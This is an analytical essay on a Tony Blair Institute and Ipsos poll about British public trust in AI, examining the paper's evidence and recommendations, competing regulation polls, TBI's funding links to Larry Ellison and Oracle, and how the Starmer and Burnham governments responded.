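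Questioning the same people before and after they start using AI would give better evidence. Ipsos may already have such data, because both samples came from the KnowledgePanel and several hundred members could have answered in both 2024 and 2025. Matching their answers would show whether new users had become less worried than similar people who still didn't use AI. An experiment would give even stronger evidence. Researchers could give a randomly chosen group access to AI and training, then compare its views with everyone else's.

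## How the institute argued from the poll, and what interests it has

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) argues that the government's growth plan depends on people and public services adopting AI, and that people will adopt it only if they trust it. Because the poll shows that many don't, TBI concludes that ministers should build "justified trust", by which it means confidence in systems that deserve it.

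TBI splits this trust into confidence in the intentions of whoever deploys an AI system and confidence that the system works. The survey results in the paper provide some evidence on whether people think AI works, through the question about distrust of AI content, but little on intentions. On intentions, TBI cites earlier research by DSIT, in which people judged data sharing mainly by who was doing it. They trusted the NHS and academic researchers more than social-media companies or the government.

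The second step, that adoption needs trust, doesn't hold for every kind of AI. YouGov found in 2026 that worries about privacy and trust did not seem to stop Britons from using AI regularly. TBI itself distinguishes tools that people choose, such as ChatGPT, from systems that make decisions about them, such as software that checks benefit claims. Claimants can't decline the second kind, so distrust affects its adoption through courts, elections and people's refusal to share data.

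TBI argues that unfair systems destroy trust, and its example is SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud, which a court stopped in 2020. TBI writes that SyRI wrongly accused about 26,000 people, but that figure comes from a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. Both cases support TBI's point. They also show that the public had good reason to distrust the state, and explanation would not have removed that distrust.

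The argument is therefore stronger for AI in public services than for chatbots, yet the poll's question about barriers concerned generative AI.

### What the five recommendations rest on

| Recommendation | What the 2025 survey contributes | What else TBI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about useful applications instead of efficiency | Comfort varied between uses at work and in schools | Earlier Ipsos waves; DSIT research on voters' priorities |
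| Test AI in real services and publish the results | 38% cited distrust of AI content | Research on the limits of laboratory tests; NHS and foreign examples |
| Strengthen the regulators of each sector | More people saw risk than opportunity | Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys; an earlier TBI paper |
| Train workers | Confident workers more often expected AI to help them | Research on workers' mistakes with AI; government analysis of exposed industries |
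| Hold open days and lectures, and build a national AI centre | Weekly users saw less risk than non-users | Mostly TBI's own judgement |

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI)'s argument for training comes closest to being based on the survey, although Ipsos did not test whether training makes anyone more confident. TBI also cites research by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which two-thirds of employees admitted relying on AI output without checking it and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI. That is a good reason for training, but those employees trust AI too much, so a good course would make them trust it less. TBI doesn't discuss what should happen if better-informed people decide to use AI less.

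The plan for public engagement has the least evidence behind it. TBI proposes open days at places that use AI, a centre with interactive exhibits, and broadcast lectures like the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures. The survey evidence for the plan is the gap in attitudes between people who use AI and people who don't. Even if using AI caused that gap, watching a radiologist work with AI at an open day is different from using ChatGPT every week.

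TBI's advice on evaluation would be sensible whatever the poll had found. TBI wants small pilots that include vulnerable groups, followed by public reports on what worked and what didn't. It would judge an AI system by whether it improves on the existing service, which may itself be slow or biased.

The advice on communication does not fit well with this. TBI wants every public AI project to come with a summary of how the service would run without AI, emphasising the "poorer social outcomes this involves", but the pilots are supposed to test whether outcomes would be poorer. Political leaders would also deliver the messages, although the DSIT research suggests that people trust the government less than they trust the NHS.

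TBI's choice of success stories is also odd. It suggests that ministers celebrate British firms, such as Babylon Health and DeepMind, so that AI's benefits don't seem to flow to foreign shareholders. But Babylon's UK business went into administration in 2023, and Google has owned DeepMind since 2014.

### The 72% and the missing AI bill

TBI's evidence on regulation comes mainly from *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey of 3,513 British adults that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. In it, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten points in two years. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of seriously harmful AI products, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*.

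TBI's chart heading changes "laws and regulations" to "stricter laws and regulations", which exaggerates the public's demand for regulation. This does not help TBI's case for light-touch regulation, so the change is more likely to be careless than deliberate.

TBI accepts that people want the government rather than industry to lead on oversight. It calls for shared technical expertise, certification and liability rules, and much more funding than the £10 million so far allocated to regulators' work on AI. It points out that the Financial Conduct Authority lacks the capacity to audit the AI systems that score millions of people for credit. Yet TBI advises against "a big, all-encompassing 'AI bill'". It argues that copyright and public safety need different treatment, and that sector rules can be strict where necessary without blanket bans. It also worries that restrictive regulation would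 delay useful applications and burden developers.

The 72% figure is consistent with all of this, because someone who wants laws on AI may be as happy with six narrow acts as with one broad one. The harder question is whether regulators should have binding powers over the companies that build the most powerful models, as Labour's 2024 manifesto promised. TBI mentions the government's "ambition" in this area, but most of its chapter is about the regulators of particular sectors.

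In contrast to TBI, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that the lack of regulation is itself holding back adoption. Many police forces have hesitated to use newer biometric technology without a clear legal framework, most GPs in a study by the Royal College of GPs and the Nuffield Trust saw weak oversight as an obstacle, and major insurers want to exclude AI risks from company policies. Her colleague Nuala Polo says in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* that the government's bet on AI "requires public trust". TBI also starts from that premise, but the two institutes disagree about whether trust needs binding rules before AI spreads or mainly good experiences as it spreads.

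Newer polling supports Parker, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults on regulation alone, and Parker reports that 89% thought it important to regulate AI independently and 82% supported mandatory safety tests. ITIF, a US think tank that generally prefers light regulation, published a poll closer to TBI's view, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024).

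| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, published July 2024 | Act responsibly at the cost of speed, or quickly to stay at the frontier | 43% to 39% |
| ITIF, published July 2024 | Policymakers should be careful about new laws, to avoid unintended consequences | 56% agreed |
| TBI and Ipsos, mid-2025 | Adopt AI cautiously and perhaps fall behind, or rapidly and lose some jobs faster | 60% to 23% |
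| Ada Lovelace Institute, late 2025 | AI products should wait until proved safe, even if that is slower | 89% agreed |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, late 2025 | Keeping up with other countries matters, even with lighter rules | 38% agreed |

People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster offers no alternative, so the 89% and the 56% are both weaker evidence than they look. Each figure also suits the organisation that published it. The questions with two options are better evidence, and on those more people chose the cautious option, narrowly in ITIF's poll and by a wide margin in the one Ipsos ran for TBI. In *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 UK adults, people also preferred safety to economic opportunity on all six trade-offs offered, including one on access to NHS data.

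TBI writes that the wish for government leadership and safeguards is especially strong among younger people, "a key Labour constituency", but it gives no figures, and the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey seems to contradict the claim. According to a summary of that survey by the research organisation NatCen, adults under 45 lean towards oversight by companies, while those aged 55 and over favour the government or independent bodies. Younger people might still care more about particular safeguards, such as a right of appeal, but TBI appears to have reversed the age groups' views on who should be in charge.

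### Persuading the public or slowing down

A government that learns its voters distrust a technology could explain it better or introduce it more slowly. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) rules out slowing down early, writing that the answer is not to "pause the AI opportunities agenda until attitudes shift". After that, it can use the poll only to show how much persuading there is to do. TBI left out the strongest evidence for slowing down, the 60% in the same survey who preferred caution.

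TBI anticipates part of this objection. It says trust "cannot be achieved simply through marketing or persuasion" and that it doesn't want uncritical acceptance. In its account, people with healthy attitudes understand AI's benefits and risks, and feel able to influence how others develop and use it. TBI also says people should demand high standards and governments should meet them.

This is a fair reply to the charge of wanting propaganda, but it doesn't address informed people who still object. TBI writes that systems which cause harm or bring no benefit "should be improved", but doesn't say that anyone should withdraw them. The public could visit AI projects, comment on them and appeal against individual decisions, but none of the five recommendations gives people a way to stop a project. Pilots would still slow some projects, and published failures would make a bad system harder to defend.

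TBI also compares its communication plan to public-health campaigns that raised vaccine uptake. A vaccine is a specific product that has passed trials before the campaign begins. AI, as TBI says, is an umbrella term for many systems, and some of them don't work. The comparison would be fair for a campaign about one tested system, but a campaign to improve attitudes to AI in general would encourage people to trust many systems, including ones not yet shown to work.

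TBI ends the paper by appealing to party interest, concluding that building trust will matter for "Labour's ability to defeat populists in the next election". The line shows that TBI was trying to convince Labour. It is an unusual ending for a paper whose co-authors include two pollsters and an Oxford professor, and it gives sceptical voters who support other parties a reason to discount the rest.

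### TBI's other work on AI in government

By the time of the poll, TBI had been pressing for AI in government for well over a year. In July 2024 it published *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, which estimated that AI could save about a fifth of public-sector workers' time. To get this figure, its researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, assess which tasks in a US database of occupations AI could help with. The estimate therefore depends on how well a language model can judge work from a short description, because the researchers did not measure time saved in British offices. Such estimates support the first step in TBI's argument, that wider adoption of AI will bring growth and better services.

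TBI also worked on health data. *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, describes a May 2024 TBI paper that proposed a single point of access to NHS records, hosted outside the NHS but under government control. Both ideas appeared in the government's ten-year plan for the NHS, after a TBI policy director joined an official working group on the plan. TBI called Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose" in a February 2025 paper on a national data library.

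Geoghegan and colleagues report that Tom Westgarth joined the small government team working on the AI Opportunities Action Plan while TBI paid his salary. In the poll, TBI was therefore asking the public about the prospects of a plan that one of its employees had helped to prepare.

### Ellison's money and the dispute over it

TBI is far larger than other British think tanks. Its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) reports turnover of $161.3 million, up from $145.3 million in 2023, and an average of 786 employees. More than 90% of TBI's 122 active projects involved technology-driven support to governments. Blair takes no pay and is the company's only member. TBI says that "a diversified funding model" strengthens its independence, but its summary of the accounts doesn't break income down by donor.

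Reporters have supplied some of the missing information. The personal foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, has given or pledged at least £257 million to TBI since 2021, according to Geoghegan and colleagues. Because the total includes pledges, it can't be compared directly with a single year's turnover. The New Statesman, which also published the investigation, called TBI "a think tank like no other in the UK" because of that money.

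Oracle has an interest in governments buying more technology, and has earned £1.1 billion from the UK public sector since the start of 2022. The reporters interviewed 29 current and former TBI employees, most of them anonymously. Some described joint retreats with Oracle and work that felt like selling its products, and two recalled sections on risk starting to disappear from their draft reports. In an August 2024 paper, TBI found "good reasons" for building new NHS records with an existing system that Oracle runs. The reporters do not allege anything illegal.

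TBI replies that it and Oracle are separate, that it doesn't promote the commercial interests of Oracle or any other supplier, and that governments choose their own technology. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, has said there is "no conflict of interest" and that donations are ringfenced. TBI also points out that Ellison is one of many major funders. Blair's enthusiasm for AI may well be sincere, as the reporters accept. If so, Ellison's money would have let people who already agreed with him hire more staff and publish more papers, without his needing to buy anyone's opinion.

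A second dispute began in September 2026. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"*, reported that companies pay TBI at least $25,000 a year to belong to a network that offers "networking" at party conferences. Internal documents list Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell AI services, among the members. The accusation in the headline is a quote from Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. TBI denied doing anything improper, compared the network to ordinary event sponsorship, and said it had a rigorous independence policy and did not lobby for members.

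A few days later a source claimed that one company had paid £500,000 to join. *Tony's minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) recounts that TBI accused the reporters of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda" and stopped answering them. Neither article shows that these companies had any part in the 2025 poll.

### How much this matters for the poll

TBI's paper names neither Ellison nor Oracle. Readers can see from the cover that TBI was behind the poll, but not who funds TBI. The paper doesn't recommend an Oracle product. TBI's donors have a more general interest in a government that adopts AI quickly and avoids rules that would hinder adoption.

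Several facts support the poll's independence. Ipsos, a respected company, chose the sample and published the tables, and two of its researchers are co-authors. Helen Margetts, the Oxford co-author, had also worked with Ada Lovelace and Turing researchers on the study by Sippy and colleagues. When the TBI paper came out, she stressed institutions more than persuasion. She said in *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025) that enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in public bodies "to manage and regulate these technologies".

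The headline about risk to the economy helped TBI's argument, even though an institute that promotes AI might be expected to want a different result. TBI was calling for a national programme to win the public over, and it would have had no case for one if people were already delighted with AI. It left out the results that were harder for it to use, on cautious adoption and NHS triage.

TBI also thanks seven outside reviewers and notes that they don't necessarily endorse the paper. They include Daisy McGregor of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Tim Flagg of UKAI, a trade body for AI companies. Others came from the Royal Society, the think tank Demos, the Foreign Office and the Centre for the Governance of AI. No reviewer is listed as coming from a trade union, a patients' group or the Ada Lovelace Institute, any of which might have asked why the paper didn't consider going slower.

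If TBI's interests had an effect, it was therefore most likely on which results it chose and how it interpreted them. There is no sign that its interests affected the sample.

### What ministers did

Two days after publication, the Oxford Internet Institute's website carried much of TBI's press release in its account of work by Margetts, a professor there. Margetts and Mökander repeat two errors from the release, the "main barrier" wording and the statement that more than half of respondents had not used AI. A few lines earlier, the same page quotes Margetts saying that half of them had.

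Ministers do not appear to have published a reply to the poll, but Keir Starmer's government soon did what TBI had advised on regulation. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in early December 2025 that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill", almost the words TBI had used. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, noted that the Ada Lovelace Institute published new polling a day after the minister's remarks.

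The similar wording doesn't show that TBI changed the policy. Starmer had said in January 2025, before Ipsos began its fieldwork, that the UK would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". TBI also acknowledges that its proposals on training and governance mirror ones the government had already signalled in the action plan and in a review of technology adoption. Recommendations that agreed with existing policy are easier to find than any that ministers took from the paper.

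Andy Burnham's government has put more emphasis on AI's dangers. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, Burnham warns of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement that lets independent experts check how developers manage risks. The latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

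One of Burnham's four aims is that the public "can be confident AI is a force for good", which is close to TBI's idea of justified trust. He was responding to a letter from the government's AI Security Institute and to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and his announcement does not mention TBI, the poll, or TBI's open days, lectures or exhibition centres. He is asking companies to be transparent and other countries to agree standards, but he has not promised a general AI bill. A separate bill tightens cyber security rules for essential services. After Burnham's first four months in office, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that his plans could also change quickly.
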